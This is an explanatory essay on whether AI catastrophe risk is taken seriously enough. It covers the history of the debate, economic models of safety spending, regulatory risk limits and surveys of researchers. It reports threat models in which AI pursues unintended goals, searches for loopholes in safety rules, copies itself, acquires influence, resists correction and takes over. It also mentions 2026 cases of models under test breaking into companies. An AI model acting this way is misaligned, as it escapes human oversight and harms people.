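# Whether AI risk is taken seriously enough, and how that affects the chance of catastrophe

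## The claim that AI risk is not taken seriously enough

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks that otherwise require human thought, such as writing, programming and research. Some of the people who build it think future versions that are more capable could cause a disaster at least as bad as a nuclear war. Many of them also think that scientists, companies, governments and the public don't take this danger seriously enough, and that this neglect makes disaster more likely. Other researchers respond that people already worry about it enough or too much, or that the worry itself does harm.

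### The vocabulary

An *AI catastrophe* is an outcome, caused by AI, that kills a large share of humanity or permanently ends human control of the future. Writers set the threshold differently. In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours uses "existential" only for extinction or an equally permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. A disaster that killed two billion people would not be existential by that definition if the survivors recovered.

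People could cause a catastrophe by using AI as a weapon, for instance to design a pathogen, or by losing control of the AI itself. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), a paper by 25 researchers whose final version appeared in *Science* in May 2024, describes how control could be lost. Developers train a system by rewarding some of its behaviour. The reward usually misses part of what they wanted, and the training examples never cover every situation the system will meet later, so the system may pursue a goal that nobody intended. If it is also very good at hacking, persuasion and planning, it could acquire money and influence and copy itself across the world's servers, and people might then be unable to stop it. The paper also describes how people could lose control gradually, without any AI seizing power, as companies and armies hand over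 one decision after another because human checking is slow and expensive and their competitors have dropped it.

*Alignment* is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. In his 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist and Turing Award winner, illustrated why this is hard with the simple case of an AI that has a goal G and safety rules S written in ordinary language. S can only approximate what people find unacceptable. If the system can reach G under every reading of S, there is no conflict. If it can't, it searches for loopholes in S to reach G, much as a company's lawyers look for the most profitable reading of a tax code.

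A *frontier developer* is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable AI models. *P(doom)* is an informal term for a person's probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Bengio cited a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction-level harm. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about AI, said the median researcher gives "something like a 10% chance" that AI kills everyone if people keep building it. A P(doom) is hard to interpret unless the outcome and the condition are stated.

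### How the complaint arose, and who rejects it

Concern about AI risk dates from the early years of computing. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that people should at some stage expect the machines "to take control" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012). The mathematician I. J. Good (1966) argued that, because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine better than any human at all intellectual work could design a still better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good also made a mild, early form of the complaint that AI risk is neglected when he wrote that it was curious that this point was made "so seldom outside of science fiction".

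Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) argued in The Independent on 1 May 2014 that AI risk was not taken seriously enough. In *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, published while a Hollywood film about machine superintelligence was in cinemas, they warned against dismissing the idea as fiction. Three of the four were physicists (Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek), and the other, Stuart Russell, had co-written a leading AI textbook. They compared humanity's response to AI to hearing that a superior alien civilisation would arrive in a few decades and just replying that we would leave the lights on. They thought this was more or less what was happening. Their evidence was that "little serious research" went on outside non-profit institutes, of which they named four. They gave no count of papers, people or money, so this was only the impression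 of well-placed observers.

In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank in Washington, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse, and named Hawking and Elon Musk among them (ITIF, 2016). The alarmists had won 27% of a public vote over ten nominees. The vote is weak evidence of public opinion, but the award does show that a policy institute saw no risk to itself in mocking the idea. ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, argued that doomsday talk frightens policymakers and the public, and so erodes support for research that would raise productivity and wages. The subject still attracted funding. Hawking spoke at the launch of a £10 million research centre on the future of intelligence, which the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity* describes as a joint venture of four universities.

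The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023, says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers said that experts found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short text would let them see how many others shared it. The signatories included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. In the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, asked for the same level of effort that the world had given to nuclear risk, but did not put a figure on it.

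The best-known critics, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), replied the same day with *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published on fast.ai. They allowed that recent progress had perhaps made a rogue AI more likely, but denied that preventing one was a global priority. They argued that a global priority must be urgent as well as important, and that in 2023 the world faced a pandemic, a war that made nuclear attack an imminent threat, and climate change. They added that AI was already doing harm, and would deepen inequality and give unscrupulous governments and companies new power over people. In their view, a reckless or malicious person using AI could do the same damage as a rogue AI, and do it sooner. They also distrusted those raising the alarm, because rules against future rogue systems might entrench the power of the companies whose leaders had signed the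 statement.

They then argued that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments. If the signatories did not believe this, they argued, the danger depended on a scientific advance that nobody could foresee, and nearer harms should come first.

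Bengio's essay argues that a distant danger can still require work now, because laws, regulators and treaties take years or decades to set up and nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive. That seems right, and the danger looks closer since the incidents of 2026, in which AI models under test broke into real companies. His answer to the worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms is weaker. He wrote that nobody asks people to stop discussing climate change for fear of harming the discussion of child labour, and that recent AI bills tend to cover both near and distant risks. But neither his essay nor the fast.ai reply measured whether talk of extinction does draw attention away from present harms.

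Other sceptics dispute the risk itself as well as its ranking. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown, TVW reported. He thinks the biggest danger is that a few owners will capture AI and control what everybody reads.

Bengio and colleagues called society's response "incommensurate" with the progress that many experts expected. They cited an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications concerned safety, and they asked big technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. In his own essay, Bengio conceded that people now discussed extreme risks and no longer systematically ridiculed them, and that many decision-makers knew of them. "But we are still not taking them seriously enough," he wrote. He feared that humanity would sleepwalk, or even race, towards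 a catastrophe that many had known was possible but too few had made it a priority to prevent.

By 2026 official bodies were giving such warnings too. In July a United Nations scientific panel warned that unchecked AI progress might pose catastrophic risks (Reuters, *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*, 2026). In September mathematicians urged the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, to declare an emergency (Times Higher Education, *Royal Society urged to declare AI 'emergency'*, 2026). *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Hinton, Bengio and scientists from OpenAI and Anthropic, took up Good's old question.

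Hindustan Times' *'Extinction in few years'* quotes Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has invested heavily in Anthropic, as telling the BBC that governments were more aware than before but "still nowhere". He expected human extinction within a few years unless they acted, and wanted a worldwide halt to the training of new models. He did see some progress. The Brussels Times' *Skype co-founder fears human exctinction due to AI* reports his example, that the Trump administration had blocked the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models.

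The complaint has changed over time. Good objected to the lack of any discussion, Hawking and his co-authors to the lack of research, Bengio to the lack of priority, and Tallinn now objects to the lack of action. Rising awareness therefore doesn't refute the current version, since its defenders accept that awareness has risen. But if the demand changes each time people meet it, no amount of concern could satisfy it unless someone says in advance how much would be enough.

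### Four steps of seriousness

"Taking AI risk seriously" can mean several things. Here, *seriousness* means how far a person or institution believes in the risk, gives it high priority and makes sacrifices to reduce it. It helps to split this into four steps.

The first step in taking AI risk seriously is to believe the risk is real, which means giving catastrophe a probability too large to ignore. The second is to worry about it. Worry that people report in surveys is called *stated concern*. The third is to rank the risk above other matters. An issue's *salience* is how much it weighs against others when people vote, spend or set agendas. The last step is *costly action*, which means giving something up for safety, such as money, computing power, speed or market share.

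A minister might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and say, sincerely, that it keeps her awake, yet spend her week on housing and hospitals. She might also vote against a bill that would make her country's leading AI company wait six months before releasing a model, because a rival country would gain that time. She believes in the risk and worries about it, but she gives it low priority and is unwilling to give up much to reduce it. She can hold this position without hypocrisy or contradiction. Bengio feared that many decision-makers are in the same position.

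Surveys measure the early steps far more easily than the later ones. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), respondents used a slider to rate the likelihood, from 0% to 100%, that AI leads to human extinction in the next decade or two. They also rated how large the impact on society would be, and chose whether humanity should speed up AI progress, keep the current rate, slow down or pause indefinitely. The slider measures belief. The policy question is at best a weak test of the fourth step, because respondents give up nothing by choosing "pause", don't have to weigh AI against concerns such as food prices, and may never vote on the issue.

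Judging the fourth step requires looking at conduct. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, and would wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build its successors. In the essay, which Hindustan Times reported on, he added that no incident had prompted the delay. Six weeks is a real sacrifice in a commercial race, though its size is hard to judge from outside.

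Conduct is also an unreliable guide to belief. The fast.ai dilemma rests on the inference that executives who kept their data centres running can't really have believed that extinction was near. But they might have believed it and kept going anyway, because a company that shuts down alone leaves the race to its rivals and may expect the danger to stay about the same. Bengio calls the general difficulty the coordination problem, meaning that billions of people and many companies and countries each follow their own interests. An executive who cannot stop alone can still campaign for a rule that stops everyone, and whether he does so is better evidence of what he believes than whether he keeps the data centres running. Delaying a product doesn't show that a company fears catastrophe either, since it may only fear lawsuits or bad publicity.

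### Three questions in one

Tallinn makes a factual claim (no government has realised what is coming), a demand (halt training) and a prediction (extinction unless governments act). The general claim that AI risk is not taken seriously enough likewise covers how seriously people take the risk, how seriously they should take it, and what difference more seriousness would make. One can accept any of the three parts and doubt the others. A sceptic may agree that governments do very little but think this is about right, while a pessimist who wants far more effort may expect it to fail.

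The factual question of how seriously people take AI risk is the easiest to research. Polls and expert surveys show whether people believe in the risk and worry about it. Budgets, staff numbers, research output and laws show how highly they prioritize it and what they give up to reduce it. 80,000 Hours estimates that only a few thousand people work on the most important challenges from AI, far fewer than work on climate change. Such estimates can be checked, but they depend heavily on who is counted.

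Deciding how seriously people ought to take AI risk requires a standard, such as a cost-benefit test or a limit on tolerable risk, which a head count cannot supply. *Adequate seriousness* is a level of costly action that meets the stated standard. Judging whether action meets it depends on values and on evidence about the probability of catastrophe, the cost of precautions and the size of the benefits that caution would delay. Complaints that AI risk is neglected can fall far short of supplying such a standard. Bengio and colleagues, for example, justified their request for one-third of budgets by the stakes and the difficulty of the open problems, but did not calculate that share. Comparing it with their 1–3% figure does not give the shortfall either, because that figure is a share of publications.

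Bengio's argument for more effort rests on expected loss. Critics have compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite stake makes even a tiny chance of God's existence decisive. He replied that a 5% chance is not tiny, and that losses need not be infinite to require attention under ordinary decision theory. This is a good answer for someone who accepts the 5%, but it doesn't settle how much to spend, which depends on how far spending would lower that chance.

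So what people should do depends on how taking AI risk seriously affects the chance of catastrophe, and evidence about that is the hardest to get. Experiments can test whether information about AI risk changes what people think or do. Histories of earlier dangers show what alarm has achieved before, and the response to the AI failures of 2026 gives some evidence of what it achieves now. Forecasters can give a *conditional estimate*, the probability of catastrophe given a specified level of effort or response, and theorists can model the race between developers.

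It is debatable whether taking AI risk more seriously would make catastrophe more or less likely. Lazar and his co-authors feared that alarm would entrench the companies best placed to abuse AI. Bengio, on the other side of the debate, worried that the familiar fear of a rival country's supremacy might outweigh the more speculative fear of losing control of AI. If so, a government that came to believe in AI's power might speed up its development. Bengio and colleagues expected more safety research to reduce the risk, but acknowledged that nobody knows whether it can solve the fundamental problems in time. If it can't, they wrote, only extreme governance measures would keep competing developers from cutting corners.

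## Theory: how much effort would be enough

Economists and safety regulators decide how much to spend on preventing deaths from road accidents, air pollution and nuclear reactors. Some compare the cost of a precaution with the value of the lives it should save. Others set a limit on the risk and require whoever creates it to stay below it. Researchers have tried both methods on AI. Their answers range from spending nothing to giving up almost everything people consume, and most of the spread comes from a few inputs that nobody has measured.

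### Pricing the risk

Cost-benefit analysis needs a price for safety, and economists infer one from how people trade money against small risks. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call this $10 million the *value of a statistical life*. It isn't what anyone would pay to escape certain death. US agencies use figures of about $10 million or more when they write safety rules.

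In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applied this price to AI. A 1% chance of death times $10 million is $100,000 a person, while American economic output (GDP) is about $85,000 a person each year. By this measure, the average American should give up more than a year's income to remove a 1% risk. The money protects the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years, so it makes sense to spread the payment out. If the danger comes once in the next 10 to 20 years, the payment is roughly 5–10% of income a year.

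Jones compared this with Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Americans cut back their activity enough to reduce GDP by nearly 4%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large as that from Covid, so he suggested that a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile. He admitted that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. Covid deaths were also already happening and could be counted. The comparison shows that a rich country can quickly give up several per cent of its income to protect lives, but it doesn't show that spending on AI safety would protect lives.

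His model contains a single decision. A typical person divides income between consumption and reducing an extinction risk that arrives once, at the end of a period of five to twenty years. Safety spending costs some enjoyment now and improves the odds of being alive later. The best split is the one at which another dollar would do equal good on either side. Jones rewrote that condition as:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

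Here s is the share of income that goes to safety, δ is the chance of extinction, and V is the value of the rest of a life, counted in years of consumption. If a life is worth $10 million and a person consumes $56,000 a year, V is about 180. The remaining term, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones thought 0.01 was a plausible minimum for η. With that value and a 1% risk, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 0.018, so the best share is about 1.8% of GDP.

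For exact answers he had to guess how the risk responds to money. In his baseline the risk is 1% over ten years if nobody spends anything. Half of it will remain whatever people spend, and spending one full year's GDP would remove half of the rest. Future generations count for nothing. The best share is then 15.8% of GDP, every year for a decade. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

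| Assumption | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Extinction risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| The risk starts at 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk instead of half | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| Money can remove only a tenth of the risk | 0 | 1% |
| The risk starts at 0.1% | 0 | 0.1% |
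| One future generation counts too | 29.5 | 0.56% |

The best share to spend falls when spending is ineffective. It reaches zero well before spending becomes useless, because spending is only worth starting if the first dollar buys more than a dollar's worth of safety. The best share can also fall when spending is very effective, because less money is needed to remove most of the removable risk. If spending a year's GDP removed 80% of that risk, the best share would be 12.5%.

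These shares look too high even at Jones's own price for a life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000, but it would lower the chance of extinction by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The mismatch seems to arise because the March 2025 version of the model compares the effect of ten years' spending with the cost of one year's. If all ten years' cost is counted, the same equations give zero spending for a 1% risk and 8.3% of GDP for a 5% risk. The case for very large spending therefore still holds for someone who expects a 5% risk within ten years. For someone who expects 1%, it holds only if they also value future generations or expect the money to work much better than Jones assumed.

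Critics of such calculations point out that all of these inputs are guesses. Jones responded by running the model 10 million times with random values from wide ranges, including a starting risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. On average, the best share of GDP to spend was 8.1%. Spending at least 1% was worthwhile in 65% of the runs, and spending nothing was best in 33%. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, and the runs have the same accounting problem, so 65% is not the probability that society should spend at least 1%.

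Still, not knowing the risk is a poor reason to ignore it. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be zero or 10% should plan much as if it were 5%, because the expected loss is the same. The effectiveness of spending is harder to estimate. Researchers have at least been surveyed on how likely a catastrophe is, but Jones cited no survey or experiment on how much spending a year's GDP on safety work would reduce the risk.

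Jones's approach also gives a better answer than Bengio's to the Pascal's wager objection, that a huge loss can outweigh even a tiny probability. Each person in his baseline can lose only their own life, which has a fixed monetary value, so spending on safety isn't worthwhile below a certain level of risk. With his other baseline values, this level is about 0.24% over the decade, or 2.4% if the cost of all ten years is counted. This answer is weaker once the calculation includes the trillions of people who might live in the future. Every tenfold increase in the value at stake cuts the level to a tenth, with no limit on how low it can go. Anyone who distrusts that reasoning can leave future people out, and a high enough risk will still justify a large budget.

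### Whether to build it at all

Jones assumed that people will build advanced AI, but they could decide not to if safety spending works badly. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, imagined a planner who decides for all of humanity and wants to maximise its well-being over time. They asked how much extinction risk this planner would accept for faster economic growth, and how much the planner would pay to avoid that risk.

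Their subject is transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. It may or may not arrive (probability p1), and if it arrives, it may or may not take over the important decisions (p2). An AI that takes over may have the wrong goals from the start (p3). It may also start with good goals that later turn out to be harmful and resist correction (p4). Both of these failures end in extinction or permanent disempowerment, so

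P(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4

Someone who put all four probabilities at 50% would get a P(doom) of about 19%. Growiec and Prettner knew of no expert estimates of the four probabilities, so they chose their own values as illustrations.

Their model assumes that very fast growth requires an AI takeover. As long as people make the big decisions, they slow everything down, and consumption grows at its historical rate of about 1.75% a year. If a well-aligned AI takes over, consumption grows by 30% a year. But fast growth may not require a takeover. If people could have most of that growth while staying in charge, the planner would have far less reason to gamble on a takeover.

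In the simplest version, a misaligned AI kills everyone at the moment of takeover. The planner compares the safe, slow world with a gamble that yields either immediate extinction or enormous wealth. The two options are equally good when the chance of extinction is 1 − W0/WA, where W0 is total well-being in the slow world and WA is total well-being in the rich one. With a discount rate of 3% a year, 30% growth and a risk aversion of 1.5, that chance is 0.28%. (One passage of the paper gives 0.0028%, but the figure in the underlying table is 0.28%.) The planner would accept certain extinction only if it came at least 196 years after the takeover.

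The limit is so low because the formula caps well-being, however much wealth grows, when risk aversion is above 1. Risk aversion controls how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under the cap, growth adds little to lives that are already comfortable, while extinction takes everything away. Cutting growth from 30% to 5% lowers the limit only from 0.28% to 0.11%, but changing risk aversion has a much larger effect. The limit is about 0.001% when risk aversion is 2 and 45% when it is 1. At 0.7, with the same growth and discount rate, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction, because the possible wealth has infinite value. This reverses the objection about tiny probabilities, since a tiny chance of immense wealth now justifies almost certain extinction. Growiec and Prettner prefer a value above 1 because most estimates of individuals' risk aversion are in that range,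 but they admit that applying such estimates to the survival of humanity is unexplored.

The 0.28% also depends on where the scale of well-being starts. The formula gives life no value at some minimum level of consumption, and the published tables can be reproduced only if people today consume about 47,000 times this minimum. For someone who spends $47,000 a year, the minimum would be one dollar a year. That puts people today within half a per cent of the highest well-being the formula allows, so growth can add almost nothing to their well-being. If they consumed 100 times the minimum instead, the same formula would give a limit of about 6%, so the published figure is much less firm than it looks. But even 6% is below the 10–25% that Growiec and Prettner report from the heads of leading AI companies, so the gamble those executives describe would fail this test under either assumption.

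Growiec and Prettner assumed that nobody can halt AI, and asked what share of consumption the planner would give up every year, forever, to make it completely safe. They set risk aversion at 1, which should keep the answers low. The planner would still give up 87.5% of all consumption to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction, and at least 10% even at the low probabilities they link to Yann LeCun.

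The comparison with LeCun is misleading. He has put the overall chance of doom below 0.01%. To reproduce a figure that low, Growiec and Prettner assumed a 50% chance that transformative AI arrives and a 1% chance for each step after that. But their payment calculation starts at the takeover, when the remaining risk is about 2%. Under the same assumptions, the chance that a takeover ever happens is only 0.5%. With 3% discounting and 30% growth, accounting for that chance cuts the payment from 25% of consumption to about 0.14%, which is still about $27 billion a year for the United States alone.

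The planner also pays for perfect safety, which nobody can provide. The payment is therefore the most that a complete solution could be worth, and it doesn't show how much to spend on research that might fail. Growiec and Prettner call the present underinvestment "colossal". They may be right, but their figures can't support that conclusion without an estimate of what the money would achieve. Jones tried to include such an estimate.

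They also argue that a few political leaders and company heads will probably decide whether to deploy transformative AI, and that their careers suggest they are unusually willing to take risks. These leaders could accept a gamble that most people would refuse, which matters for who should apply the test.

### Limits borrowed from reactors and aircraft

Regulators of dangerous industries often deal with this by setting a limit before anyone applies for permission. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give examples in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of at most 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between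 those limits, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

Stuart Russell has extended such limits to extinction. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he argued that if society accepts a one in ten million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year, it should accept a yearly extinction risk of between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concluded that AI is 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. This implies a yearly risk of about 0.1%, or roughly a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100. Making the limit for extinction 10 to 100 times stricter is a moral judgement, and it seems, if anything, lenient, because extinction is vastly worse than a meltdown.

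A limit for one plant can't be compared directly with a P(doom). The limit covers a single year, while a P(doom) usually covers decades or has no date. A reactor accident would harm a region, and engineers could study it and change the rules for other reactors. They also have long records of how often valves and pumps fail. Human extinction would happen once, to everyone, and we have no record from which to estimate its frequency. A limit per flight-hour is even harder to translate, because AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight-hour. The equivalent might be a training run, a new model or a single question to a chatbot.

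Globaia's *How It Could Go*, a visual guide to AI scenarios, converts between yearly risk and risk by 2100. If the yearly risk p stays the same for 75 years, the chance P of disaster by 2100 follows from 1 − P = (1 − p)^75. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) gave a 0.38% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, or about 1 in 20,000 a year. The tournament's AI experts gave 3%, or about 1 in 2,500 a year. The tolerable limit for an existing dam is 1 in 10,000 a year, so the superforecasters' figure is within the limit and the experts' figure is about four times the limit.

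Two disasters can be equally likely each year without being equally bad. A yearly risk of 1 in 20,000 that everyone dies means an average of about 400,000 deaths a year worldwide, far more than the average from any dam. Converting the risk to a yearly figure also spreads it evenly over time. If nearly all of it falls in the five years after someone builds the first superhuman system, the risk in each of those years is about 15 times higher.

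Even so, the conversion lets us apply all of these tests to one forecast. Spread evenly, the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 0.05% a decade. In Jones's baseline, that is too little to justify any spending unless this decade's research also lowers the risk in later decades. Under the British nuclear limits, it falls in the middle band, where operators must do whatever is practicable. It is at least 5,000 times Russell's limit. People who agree about the probability can therefore disagree about whether to do nothing or impose a ban, and better forecasts won't settle that. Madhyamam's *AI guru Stuart Russell warns of a Chernobyl-scale AI disaster without regulation* reports that Russell has urged policymakers to define acceptable levels of risk for different consequences, which would at least make the disagreement explicit.

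Limits are also useless if nobody can tell whether a system meets them. Koessler and colleagues think that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to decide alone whether a company may train or release a model, and they warn that a strict limit would reward companies for producing low estimates. They recommend that a company first state how much risk is too much, for example how far a model may raise the chance that terrorists obtain a biological weapon. The company should then work out which abilities would take a model past that point and which safeguards would bring it back. It tests for those abilities, called *capability thresholds*, because tests are more reliable than estimates of risk. Stating the limit beforehand makes it harder for the company to decide that the risk is acceptable once it has a profitable model ready. They want companies to begin this work, but think regulators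 are the most legitimate people to set the limits.

Two years later, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reported that AI developers still mostly used capability thresholds without setting an explicit level of tolerable risk, which is where other industries start. Many also judged a model by its *marginal risk*, meaning the risk it adds to some baseline, and they chose different baselines. If every company compares its new model with those its rivals have already released, each can find that its own model adds very little risk while the total risk keeps rising.

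Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants companies to calculate the probability that they will lose control of a superintelligent system. In *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* he says that it isn't enough for them to "feel good about it". He hopes that if several companies agreed on a figure, it would create the political will for worldwide safety rules. But the companies would be assessing their own systems, with the incentive that Koessler and colleagues describe.

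A rule can avoid probabilities. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) told a United States Senate forum that developers should have to show regulators that a system is safe before they release it, as makers of aircraft, reactors and medicines do. Because "safe" is too vague, he proposed starting with proof that the system won't do certain things, such as copy itself or break into other computers. He accepted that a system could pass and still do harm. But he also told the forum that even developers don't understand how their systems work inside. A strict demand for proof might therefore amount, for now, to a ban on the most capable models. Whether that is excessive depends on how large one thinks the danger is.

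### The case that little is needed

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds three sceptical arguments from the media as explicit premises and tests each. The team is not neutral, since Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 called for a six-month pause in AI development. Their reconstructions are still clearer than most of the originals.

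The Argument from Human Frailty bears most directly on how much to spend on AI risk. Its premise is that AI can threaten humanity's existence only through human failings, such as recklessness, ignorance or malice. Reducing those failings would therefore reduce the danger, and people already have good reasons to do so, whether or not superintelligence ever arrives. So there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios in which an AI takes over.

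Swoboda and colleagues think the last step fails. Having one good way to reduce a danger doesn't make other ways unnecessary, and people may need to study takeover scenarios to learn which failings matter most. They also doubt the opening claim. Several research groups might each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous when someone combines their results. A defender can call that a human failing too, but if every possible cause counts as one, the claim no longer helps anyone decide what to do. People may also be unable to correct their failings well enough, and they may have only one chance to get superintelligence right.

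These replies weaken the argument but don't refute it. In Jones's terms, a defender could say that ordinary regulation of technology already removes most of the risk that money can remove, so an extra dollar for research on AI takeover would reduce the risk very little. Nobody has measured whether this is true. If it is, even someone who thinks the danger is real should favor a small budget.

According to the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, people will have many chances to stop a dangerous AI. They can decline to build it, keep control of the power stations and chip factories it needs, deny it weapons, or switch it off. Steven Pinker's version is that people can simply choose not to build a malevolent, all-powerful computer. Swoboda and colleagues reply that the later checkpoints may fail, because a system that can out-plan and manipulate people could get around them. The earlier ones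 are more promising, and people who worry about AI risk rely on them too. But a checkpoint helps only if somebody is willing to stop there, possibly at a great loss and while competitors carry on. The argument therefore supports giving governments the power to halt a project more than it supports doing little.

Swoboda and colleagues also examined the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, and found little support for it. For example, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk, and groups that work on AI ethics continued to receive funding. This evidence is suggestive at best, because nobody knows how much attention present harms would have received without the talk of extinction. Still, it is a reason not to assume that every dollar or law aimed at catastrophe takes help away from people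 AI is harming today.

The table lists what four groups would have to do to meet each yardstick. Koessler et al. and Russell addressed companies and regulators directly, but many of the other entries are inferences from the yardsticks themselves.

| Yardstick | Researchers | Governments | Companies | The public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit test (Jones) | Measure how much risk each kind of safety work removes | Fund safety until another dollar buys less than a dollar's worth | Pay for the risk they impose on others, perhaps through a tax on AI chips | Bear the cost, about $850 per American a year for each 1% of GDP |
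| Planner's limit (Growiec and Prettner) | Estimate the chances of takeover, misalignment and failed correction | Allow transformative AI only if the risk is below the limit (0.28% in the baseline) | Stop short of transformative AI until then | Give up faster growth if the risk stays too high |
| Tolerable-risk limit (Koessler and colleagues) | Work out which abilities lead to which harms | Set the limits | State a limit, derive capability thresholds from it and obey them | Help decide, through consultations, how much risk is acceptable |
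| Proof before release (Russell) | Find ways to prove that a system won't cross a red line | Refuse release without proof and withdraw systems that cross the line | Demonstrate safety to a regulator first | Wait longer for new systems |
| Human frailty argument (reconstructed by Swoboda and colleagues) | Study error, misuse and poor oversight | Regulate these failings, with little extra for takeover scenarios | Design, test and sell AI with ordinary care | Use AI sensibly, with no special sacrifice |

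## Surveys of AI researchers and forecasters

Most of these yardsticks require a probability of catastrophe, which people usually take from surveys of AI researchers. The longest series comes from AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research project, which has asked researchers almost the same questions in four rounds since 2016.

### Four rounds of one survey

In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues and paid those who answered. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, 15% took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers of these 2,778 researchers. The most general question about catastrophe was how likely AI progress was to end up "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. The mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very large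 numbers. According to a summary by AI Impacts, about 70% wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that the median researcher in 2016 and 2022 also gave a 5% chance that AI's long-run effect would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". It adds that Zhang and colleagues got 2% with a similar question.

AI Impacts collected the fourth round of answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, a 10% response rate, and 1,580 people remained after it removed those it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question was now 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should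 You Trust on AI Doom?* gives 1% as the 25th percentile and 25% as the 75th, with some answers as high as 100%.

Researchers probably became somewhat more worried between the two rounds, but the survey figures can't show that they became twice as worried. The median researcher's figure did double, as Globaia says, but this exaggerates the change. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them change their minds. The mean rose by only two points. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the wording. In 2024, with three versions of the question pooled, the share was 51%. If two in every hundred had written 5% instead of 10%, the pooled median would have been below 10%. The response rate also fell by a third, so some of the rise may come from a change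 in who answered.

### What the question asks

AI Impacts gives randomly chosen respondents different versions of its question about the chance of an AI catastrophe, which shows how much the wording matters. In 2023 the median answer was 5% both with no deadline and with a deadline of 100 years, but 10% when the question covered only catastrophes caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. Losing control is one of several ways AI could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. But the groups differed only by chance, so naming a cause seems to have made the catastrophe easier to imagine.

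The question also combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, and AI Impacts says it doesn't know how much of the probability belongs to each. Some respondents mentioned disasters other than extinction in their written comments. So Aaron Scher overstated the result when he said that the median researcher gives about a 10% chance that AI kills everyone. The question didn't mention continuing to build AI, either.

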